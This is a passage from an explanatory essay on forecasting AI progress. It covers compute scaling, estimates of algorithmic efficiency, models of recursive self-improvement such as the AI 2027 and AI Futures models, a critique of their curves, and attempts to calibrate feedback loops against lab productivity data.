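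Equitable Growth's commentary *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. Chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did. It is hardly surprising that this takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This is the right question for a forecaster whose index is a logarithm, because steady increments in the index mean exponential growth in the underlying capability.

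When growth is steady, the production function implies that

growth rate of ideas = λ × growth rate of research input ÷ (1 − φ)

In the long run, the increment depends on how fast the budget grows. A one-off increase in the budget speeds up progress only temporarily. Under the defaults in *GATE*, software efficiency starts out doubling about once a year, with λ at 0.14 and 1 − φ at 0.32. Keeping up that rate would require research spending to grow about fivefold every year, even without the ceiling that GATE puts on software efficiency.

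### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe diminishing returns to compute. They relate the compute used to train a model to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In early scaling laws for language models, from 2020, loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had already achieved one such halving with a million times the compute, and that a second halving would require another millionfold increase.

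These laws describe loss, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in capability. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, every tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount, so each gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

The basic relationship still holds in 2026, but developers have more ways of using compute. They train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and let them work for longer on each question. *GATE* assumes that a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress now depends on how often the combined efficiency of hardware, algorithms and computing systems can double, and that nobody has yet established a regular pace for those doublings comparable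 to Moore's law.

The steady gains of recent years have therefore depended on exponentially growing inputs. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and would reach roughly 3,000 times its present level by 2030 if that continued. If each tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points, a lab that multiplies its compute by five every year gains 7 points a year for as long as it can keep this up. If the lab instead starts with 1 unit and adds 4 more every year, it gains the same 7 points in the first year, but then 2.6, 1.6 and 1.2 in the next three.

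Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the growth in compute. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, fivefold yearly growth requires spending to rise about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $100 million, its successor five years later would cost about $58 billion.

### If compute grows more slowly

Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, and suppose this yields 15 ECI points, close to the recent pace. (It is a coincidence that both numbers are 15.) If compute growth falls to 1.5 times a year, effective compute grows only 4.5 times, and the increment becomes

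15 × ln(4.5) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 8.3 points a year

A milestone 45 points away would then take 5.4 years instead of three. Compute growth of 1.5 times a year is about what better hardware alone would provide if spending levelled off. It also roughly matches the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. If compute was growing fivefold a year before the slowdown, it would then grow between 1.5 and 1.7 times a year.

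The calculation assumes a log-linear relationship, in which multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If returns get worse at larger scales, the figure of 8.3 is too high. The calculation also assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold each year, whatever happens to compute.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that are close to a threefold gain a year. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times. A study of the price of using openly available models gave about 3 times, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

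Ho and colleagues have a higher central estimate, a sixfold gain a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The uncertainty comes mostly from k, the capability that extra training compute adds. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold gain a year, while estimating it from LLaMA 3.1 models, which seemed to benefit less from extra compute, gives a 20-fold gain. By the central estimate, algorithms would have added about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gained each year on their scale if training compute had stayed the same.

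The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The median measured trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and the author forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One reader commented that a 16- to 26-fold annual fall is reasonable for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress itself.

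Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward. A later developer can train on the output of stronger models, and the compute used to produce that output isn't counted in the new model's training total. Ho and colleagues excluded such "distilled" models for this reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data may also explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. It also says that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

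A forecaster can see how much the disagreement matters by repeating the slowdown calculation. Each row below assumes that the frontier now gains 15 points a year and that compute growth then falls from 5x to 1.5x a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute's share of current progress | Points a year after the slowdown | Years to gain 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 59% | 8.3 | 5.4 |
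| 6 times | 47% | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| 20 times | 35% | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| 60 times | 28% | 11.8 | 3.8 |

A twentyfold difference between the estimates changes the wait by only about a year and a half. The observed pace is the same in every row, so if more of the progress comes from algorithms, less comes from compute. Raising the algorithmic estimate while keeping the points per tenfold of compute fixed would make the model imply faster progress than anyone has observed.

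### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Every row in the table assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute growth slowed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers at MIT FutureTech tested individual improvements and found that most gave small gains that were the same at any scale. The largest gains came from methods that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which today's language models use.

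MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew 3,360 times over about a decade, or 2.3 times a year, compared with 22,000 times, or 2.7 times a year, in an earlier study by Ho and others. For very small training runs, the paper finds that the gain could be as low as 20 times, or 1.35 times a year, which is less than hardware achieved over the same period. The paper therefore suggests that growing compute may be behind much of what looks like progress in algorithms. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

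*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that progress slows in proportion to compute growth:

future growth of the horizon = past growth of the horizon × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so growth of 1.5 times a year is about a quarter of the rate of growth of 5 times a year (ln(1.5) against ln(5)). By this rule, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 16 months once compute grew by only 1.5 times a year. In the ECI example, the yearly increment would fall from 15 points to 3.8, and gaining 45 points would take nearly 12 years. The estimate of algorithmic efficiency then makes no difference. The paper applies the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, and finds that the delay is longer for more distant milestones and for higher success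 rates.

The proportional rule is probably too pessimistic as a general law, because researchers could still find improvements with the compute they already have. But assuming independence is too optimistic if they need ever larger experiments to test their ideas. The difference between 5.4 and 12 years is much larger than anything in the table, so whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters more for a forecast than exactly how fast that progress has been.

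### From a budget to working chips

Money also takes time to turn into compute. *GATE* cites a review of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. Suppose the budget in the invented model doubles at the start, but the extra money has no effect for two years. With λ = 1, the milestone arrives in year 6 instead of year 5, and with λ = 1/2, it arrives in year 7.7 instead of 7.1.

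Buying faster also costs more per chip. Let x be the new compute installed in a year as a share of the existing stock. GATE multiplies the ordinary cost of that compute by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

where a is a timescale, set to 2 years by default, and χ sets how steeply costs rise, with a default of 4.

| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit, relative to a very slow build-out |
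|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 25% | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

If the world is installing new hardware equal to 50% of its existing stock each year, doubling its spending raises that to only 68%. GATE assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so installing 50% makes the stock grow by 20%.

Epoch AI chose the steepness by judgement, reasoning that the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary industry, for which it uses an exponent of 2. The formula applies to the world's total compute, whereas a single lab can buy chips at close to the normal price as long as it takes a small share of the supply. A lab can also enlarge its biggest training run by moving chips from other work. The largest runs can therefore grow faster than the world's total compute for some years, but not indefinitely.

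Better software avoids these delays. In GATE, hardware improvements help only the chips that companies buy afterwards, while software improvements immediately make every existing chip more productive.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A lab can spend extra money on staff or on chips, and the modifier m ignores the difference. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab with few researchers can make up for it with more compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the rest. A common formula, with both inputs equally important, is

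research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If a lab gets 100 times as much compute and hires nobody, its research output rises about 35-fold when σ is 2.58, tenfold when σ is 1, and just under twofold when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, no amount of compute could more than double output.

Modellers often set σ to 1, as *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) does in its model of how computers and researchers together produce AI progress. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also sets σ to 1, but warns that this choice matters because compute grows faster than the number of scientists in its model. If scientists were harder to replace, the best plan might spend more on hiring them.

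The available data don't settle the value of σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it from AI companies' spending in two ways. The estimate was 2.58 when the paper counted all the compute available for research, which would mean that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. It was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, when the paper instead measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of frontier models. That is effectively zero, and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

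The two measures differ because frontier models keep growing. If a lab triples its research compute while the largest training runs grow fivefold, it can run 40% fewer experiments at full scale. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The paper also warns that much of the variation in its data comes from companies increasing their training compute over time, and that its formula assumes all researchers are equally good. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also says that a shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress, but leaves most of compute's roles to future research. Whether compute limits progress matters more if AI can do researchers' work, since labs could then add research labour very quickly.

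### Will progress slow after 2026?

Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026. He thought developers could still increase trial-and-error training about tenfold before it used as much compute as the initial training on text, and then perhaps tenfold again. They could also keep raising benchmark scores by spending more each time a model runs. Once those options run out, he expects further scaling to bring smaller gains unless somebody finds a new way to use compute. He also thinks benchmarks already understate the problem, because trial-and-error training mainly improves skills where a computer can check the answers.

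How long spending can keep growing depends on the revenue from better models. OpenAI has argued that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. One participant in the thread raised the objection that if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth only twice as much, doubling the time horizon can't justify more than doubling the cost. The same participant found this implausibly simple, since a model that can handle whole projects may be worth far more than one that can do only fragments of them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that compute may stop growing exponentially if revenue from scaling is limited or grows too slowly, so it recommends tracking AI revenue.

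*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would stay fast even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve about 3-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. But if 15-fold annual growth in effective compute yields 15 points a year, 4.2-fold growth yields about 8. Even this optimistic reply implies roughly half the present pace, and it assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute.

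The fast progress of 2026 doesn't count against Ord's view, since he expected most of the slowdown to come later. It also doesn't show that better algorithms alone could sustain the pace, because compute was still growing. If compute growth slowed and the ECI kept rising by about 15 points a year, that would be much better evidence that they could.

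## What changes when AI speeds up its own development?

AI labs already use AI to write code and run experiments, so the capability index can affect its own increment. In the invented model, suppose that every point of C adds 0.2 to the yearly gain:

increment = 10 + 0.2 × C

At first the index gains 10 points a year, as before. It gains 20 a year at C = 50 and 30 a year at the milestone, C = 100. It reaches the milestone after about five and a half years instead of ten. Someone who extrapolated from the average gain over the first two years would expect the milestone in year 8.

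### Why the length of the time step matters

The figure of five and a half years assumes that the increment grows continuously, which gives C = 50 × (e^(0.2t) − 1). Capability reaches the milestone after 5.75 years if the model updates quarterly and after 7 years if it updates annually.

| End of year | C with annual steps | C with quarterly steps | C in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
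| 4 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| 6 | 99.3 | 111.3 | 116.0 |
| 7 | 129.2 | 146.0 | 152.8 |

Two errors add up here. The first is the rounding that also affects steady models. In the annual version, C is at 99.3 after six years, so the model doesn't show it reaching 100 until a year later. The second arises only when the increment changes. An annual model sets the increment at the start of the year and keeps it fixed, so progress made in January doesn't speed up progress in June. This delays C's arrival at 100 by about half a year. The error grows with the strength of the feedback and the length of the step. With two-year turns, like those of Intelligence Rising, the milestone would come in year 8.

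A modeller who needs long steps can remove the second error by calculating what continuous growth would add over a whole step. For a one-year step, that is 11.07 + 0.2214 × C. The annual model then matches the last column of the table and puts the milestone in year 6.

A long time step is sometimes more realistic, though, because a better training method helps researchers only once a lab has trained a model with it. If a lab gave its staff a new model once a year, the annual version would describe its progress better than the continuous one. For this reason, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading lab's training runs explicitly in August 2026, and very fast acceleration became less likely in its model.

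### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that two effects compete when AI speeds up its own development. Each advance makes AI more useful to researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one may be harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger. An intelligence explosion therefore isn't guaranteed, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about.

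The invented model can illustrate the possible outcomes. C is logarithmic, so a 10-point rise means that an underlying quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency, has doubled. The increment starts at 10 points a year in every row.

| How the increment changes | C reaches 100 | C reaches 200 | Later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by about 1% with each point | year 17.2 | year 63.9 | keeps slowing |
| Stays at 10 | year 10 | year 20 | steady |
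| Doubles once, at C = 50 | year 7.5 | year 12.5 | steady, at the new rate |
| 10 + 0.2 × C | year 5.5 | year 8.0 | accelerates forever |
| Rises by about 1% with each point | year 6.3 | year 8.6 | infinite in year 10 |

The underlying quantity grows exponentially in the second row, and also in the third apart from a one-off speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the last two rows, where the growth rate keeps rising even if nobody adds staff or compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the last row, where capability becomes infinite in finite time.

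The last two rows are hard to tell apart from early data. The row that ends in infinity is the slower of the two up to C = 200. A coarse time step can also hide the infinity completely. With annual steps, the index in the last row is only 227 in year 10. No real system becomes infinitely capable, so a modeller has to add a ceiling or stop trusting the equation before the date when the index becomes infinite.

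Cunningham and colleagues write the threshold in terms of elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity from a 1% change in another:

direct effect + (algorithms' effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

The direct effect is φ, the exponent in the research production function, and is usually below 1. The product in brackets is the feedback loop through AI. If the direct effect is 0.2 and the loop adds 0.6, the total is 0.8 and progress slows unless research inputs grow. If the loop adds 0.9, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates even if research inputs don't grow.

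*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of each small improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. According to the paper, a lab can cross the threshold before anyone sees faster progress. Fast progress also doesn't prove that a lab has crossed it, because other factors, such as rapidly growing spending, can cause it too.

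Fully automating AI research isn't enough to make progress keep accelerating. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the initial speed-up that automation brings from what happens afterwards. After that speed-up, progress accelerates only if a parameter r is above 1, and r is lowered by duplicated work and by new ideas becoming harder to find. Even if r is above 1, progress slows as software approaches the limits of how efficiently it can use compute.

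A loop can also start above the threshold and then fall below it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. Once it has cleared the lower branches, the harvest depends on people again. In a numerical example from Cunningham and colleagues, training consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even reducing that process's cost to zero would at most double overall efficiency. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough to use them. Capability then stops at a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

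### Automating research one task at a time

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was among the first to put this loop into a forecast. The AI Futures Project describes how it works. The main state variable is effective compute. Davidson divided AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks, and assumed that AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. The loop then runs as follows:

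1. Effective compute determines the share of research tasks that AI can do.
2. That share, together with the compute available for running AI and for experiments, determines the total research input.
3. Research input raises software efficiency through a production function with diminishing returns.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new effective compute.

In a model of this kind, automation speeds up research only a little at first and much more as it nears completion. Suppose every research task has to be completed, AI does its share instantly, and people move to the remaining tasks. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − share automated). Automating 20% of the work makes it 1.25 times as fast, 50% makes it twice as fast, and 90% makes it ten times as fast. How suddenly research accelerates therefore depends largely on how much more effective compute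 it takes to go from 20% to 100% automation, which Davidson had to estimate.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The newer data moved the date by about a decade without any change to the feedback loop. *GATE*, which uses the same approach, gives 2034 with its median settings.

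### The progress multiplier in *AI 2027*

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* took a more direct route. Their authors estimated how long human researchers would need, without further help from AI, to get from one milestone to the next. They then divided by a progress multiplier, the number of times faster research goes with AI's help:

calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

A step that would take people alone four years takes six months if AI makes research eight times as fast. But the speedup grows along the way, so the forecasters estimated it at each milestone and ran a simulation that interpolated between those estimates.

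How a model interpolates the multiplier between its starting and ending values can matter about as much as the values themselves. Consider three versions of the invented model, each with a multiplier of 1 at C = 0 and 5 at C = 100. If the multiplier rises in a straight line, the milestone comes in year 4.0. If its logarithm rises in a straight line, so that the multiplier is about 2.2 at the halfway point, the milestone comes in year 5.0. If most of the rise comes late, with a multiplier of 1 + 4 × (C ÷ 100)^4, the milestone comes in year 7.1.

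The first big milestone in *AI 2027* was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company would be if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each. One of the two timelines models was used to estimate its arrival by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, with a multiplier for how much AI sped up its own development. At median settings, this gave January 2027 if task length grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially.

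A separate model covered the period after that, with each doubling of the multiplier taking about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, all later doublings combined would take only another 2.3 years. This puts the model in the last row of the table above until it reaches its final milestone.

The AI Futures Project later found a mistake in how the timelines model used the multiplier. In the model, permanently doubling research speed made software improve twice as fast forever, which left out diminishing returns. For example, suppose research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. If AI then permanently doubles research productivity, software improves faster for a year or two, then returns to tripling every year and stays about seven and a half months ahead of where it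 would have been. Under the mistaken assumption, it would be five years ahead after five years.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, before the project had acknowledged this mistake, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the timelines model's roughly 300 lines of code. titotal's main objection, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), is to the faster-than-exponential version of the time-horizon trend, which assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. titotal found no good theoretical reason for this curve and little support for it in past data.

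Such a curve makes a forecast depend very little on measurements. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 50 months, because 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on adds up to 50. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The next table shows how long it would take to reach a working month of 167 hours.

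| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% faster than the last | Every doubling takes 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 1 second | 43 months | 96 months |
| 1 nanosecond | 50 months | 245 months |

On this curve, an AI that could complete only tasks that take a person a nanosecond would still handle month-long projects in just over four years. The starting horizon is the best-measured number in the calculation, but it has little effect on the date. The date depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured.

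The forecasters expected some such curve because, they argue, AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite by definition, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a fair argument that the trend must bend at some point, provided AI does get that far. But a forecast for 2027 also depends on whether the bend begins at a horizon of 15 minutes or ten years, which the argument doesn't establish.

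Eli Lifland, the forecaster mainly responsible for the model, read titotal's article before publication and released a revised version of the model shortly before the article came out. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but left most of them unanswered. In their reply, the authors conceded that the model was imperfect and had been built in limited time. They still considered it the least bad timelines model anyone had published, and thought publishing it was worthwhile because it showed how they had arrived at their dates and gave critics something specific to criticize.

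Others disagreed about how strict a standard the model should meet. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the criticism of the curve but defends acting on flawed models. Its author had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal in several places demands too close a match with past data. That defence is reasonable for a model that explores what might happen, but weaker for one that produces a date, because if past data can't constrain the curve, the date mostly reflects what the modellers already believed.

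### The AI Futures Model

The project's next model, from December 2025, keeps track of more variables. It still uses effective compute, but AI's contribution to research now has two parts, coding and "research taste", which means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In simplified form:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

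In the model, experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute. The two are slight complements, so extra coding labour helps less and less if compute stays fixed. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Software progress improves AI's research taste, which speeds up further progress. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research taste by 2^m and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. With compute and coding held fixed, growth accelerates when m is greater than β, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. This doesn't happen at Lifland's median settings, where each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model.

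Unlike the older model, this one also includes growth in compute, so AI can continue to advance quickly even below the threshold. The simulations range from superintelligence arriving a few months after research is fully automated to an acceleration that fades until more compute arrives.

With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year change as follows:

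- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, including the correction for diminishing returns and a bug in the old interpolation.
- Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about one year.
- Counting experiment compute as an input to research added another year.
- Updated estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend, added the last year.

Only the last of these has much to do with new measurements. Most of the five years came from changing the equations and their inputs.

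The main milestone is now the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

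The forecast still depended on the faster-than-exponential curve. In December, Kokotajlo had found that replacing it with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also assumed a four-month doubling time. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project counted this dependence among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons and had added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

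An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The starting value matters much more here than on titotal's problem curve. If uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the growth takes 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030.

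All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the forecasters chose the settings for each method by judgement and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own settings for it.

The August version also fixed a double count. Earlier versions treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. If AI already makes research twice as fast and the index gains 20 points a year, the pace without AI might be only 10. A modeller who starts from 20 and multiplies by 2 gets 40, which counts AI's help twice. All the forecasts since then assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so a slowdown imposed by a government wouldn't prove them wrong.

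METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a broadly similar conclusion to the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters instead of 33. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The paper concludes that existing trends would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, though more slowly.

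### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare their threshold with data from real labs. For this they split the loop into three parts:

return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first part by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1, meaning each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. They estimate the third part from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and find that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

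Those 4.5 points therefore have to make researchers at least twice as productive, or the next doubling will take longer than the last. That is roughly 15% more research productivity per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. At this rate, 4.5 points make research about 1.5 times as productive, but they would need to make it twice as productive. With staff and compute fixed, each doubling of efficiency would therefore take about 35%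 longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold still has an effect. With these figures, its three parts multiply to about 0.56. If a lab permanently adds 1% to its research effort, its algorithms eventually improve by 1%, the better AI adds a further 0.56%, that improvement adds 0.31%, and so on. Each addition is smaller than the last, so the total levels off at about 2.3%, compared with 1% if AI didn't help its builders at all.

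The calibration's inputs are uncertain. The engineers' estimate came with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. On the other hand, they cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year overall. That would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. But the ECI frontier rises 15 points a year, which is too slow for both tenfold algorithmic gains and 4.5 points per doubling. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each doubling must be worth about 2.7 points, which puts the threshold at 12%. The 9% is still below that, but by a smaller margin than in the original calibration.

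The test also leaves out the loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more compute, which can run without any improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues omit it from the calibration partly because they expect it to be slower. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration very loose and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

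The research gain from better AI is the hardest part to measure. A METR trial with early-2025 tools found that AI slowed experienced programmers. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

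Counts of output give higher figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day by mid-2026 as in 2024. That doesn't imply an equal rise in progress, because when code takes less effort to write, people write things that weren't worth writing before. Thomas Kwa argues in a note published by METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

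Even if AI makes coding much faster, the index may rise only modestly faster. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so research overall is 1.6 times as fast. If, as in the first row of the previous section's slowdown table, algorithms account for 41% of progress and compute for the rest, the index rises only about 25% faster. That increase would be hard to see in a year of ECI scores.

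Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures something closer to the share of tasks in Davidson's model. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading under 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, still under human supervision. The company's September system card found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. These findings are compatible, because if AI takes over 26% of the work and people move to the rest, research becomes at most 1.35 times as fast. By the same calculation, the share would have to reach 50% before research went twice as fast, and each further percentage point would add more speed than the one before.

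METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. This is consistent with a strengthening feedback loop, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The threshold depends on what would happen if staff and compute stayed the same, and AI companies keep adding both. Past scores don't show whether it has been crossed either, because steepening curves fitted the record of AI capabilities nearly as well as a single break in the trend.

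Research decisions may be a better indicator than code, because research taste drives the acceleration in the AI Futures Model. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The average of 9% a point may also hide a recent rise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 times with Mythos Preview seven months later. If fewer than about eight ECI points separated the two models, the gain per point exceeded the 15% threshold. However, only the first survey was limited to the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and both asked people to judge their own speed.

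## Can such a model represent sudden jumps?

Feedback makes the index rise faster and faster, but it still passes through every value on the way. Test results can look much less smooth. In 2026, AI systems went from failing almost completely at a set of puzzle games to solving most of them within six months. People use the word "jump" for at least three different things:

- **A jump in ability.** A new method gives AI systems, all at once, what would otherwise have taken years of ordinary progress.
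- **A threshold crossing.** The ability improves gradually, but success at a particular task depends on it so steeply that the task soon goes from nearly impossible to routine.
- **A measurement effect.** The scoring rule hides progress until late, or testers run the same system in a different way and get a very different result.

Only a jump in ability requires the capability index itself to jump.

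### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

In the section on units, every 10 points of C divided the failure rate by e, or about 2.7. If the failure rate per step falls in the same way and C rises by 10 a year, progress looks like this:

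| Year | Reliability per step | Success on 5-step tasks | Success on 50-step tasks | Average mistakes in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.8% | 20% | almost 0 | 13.6 |
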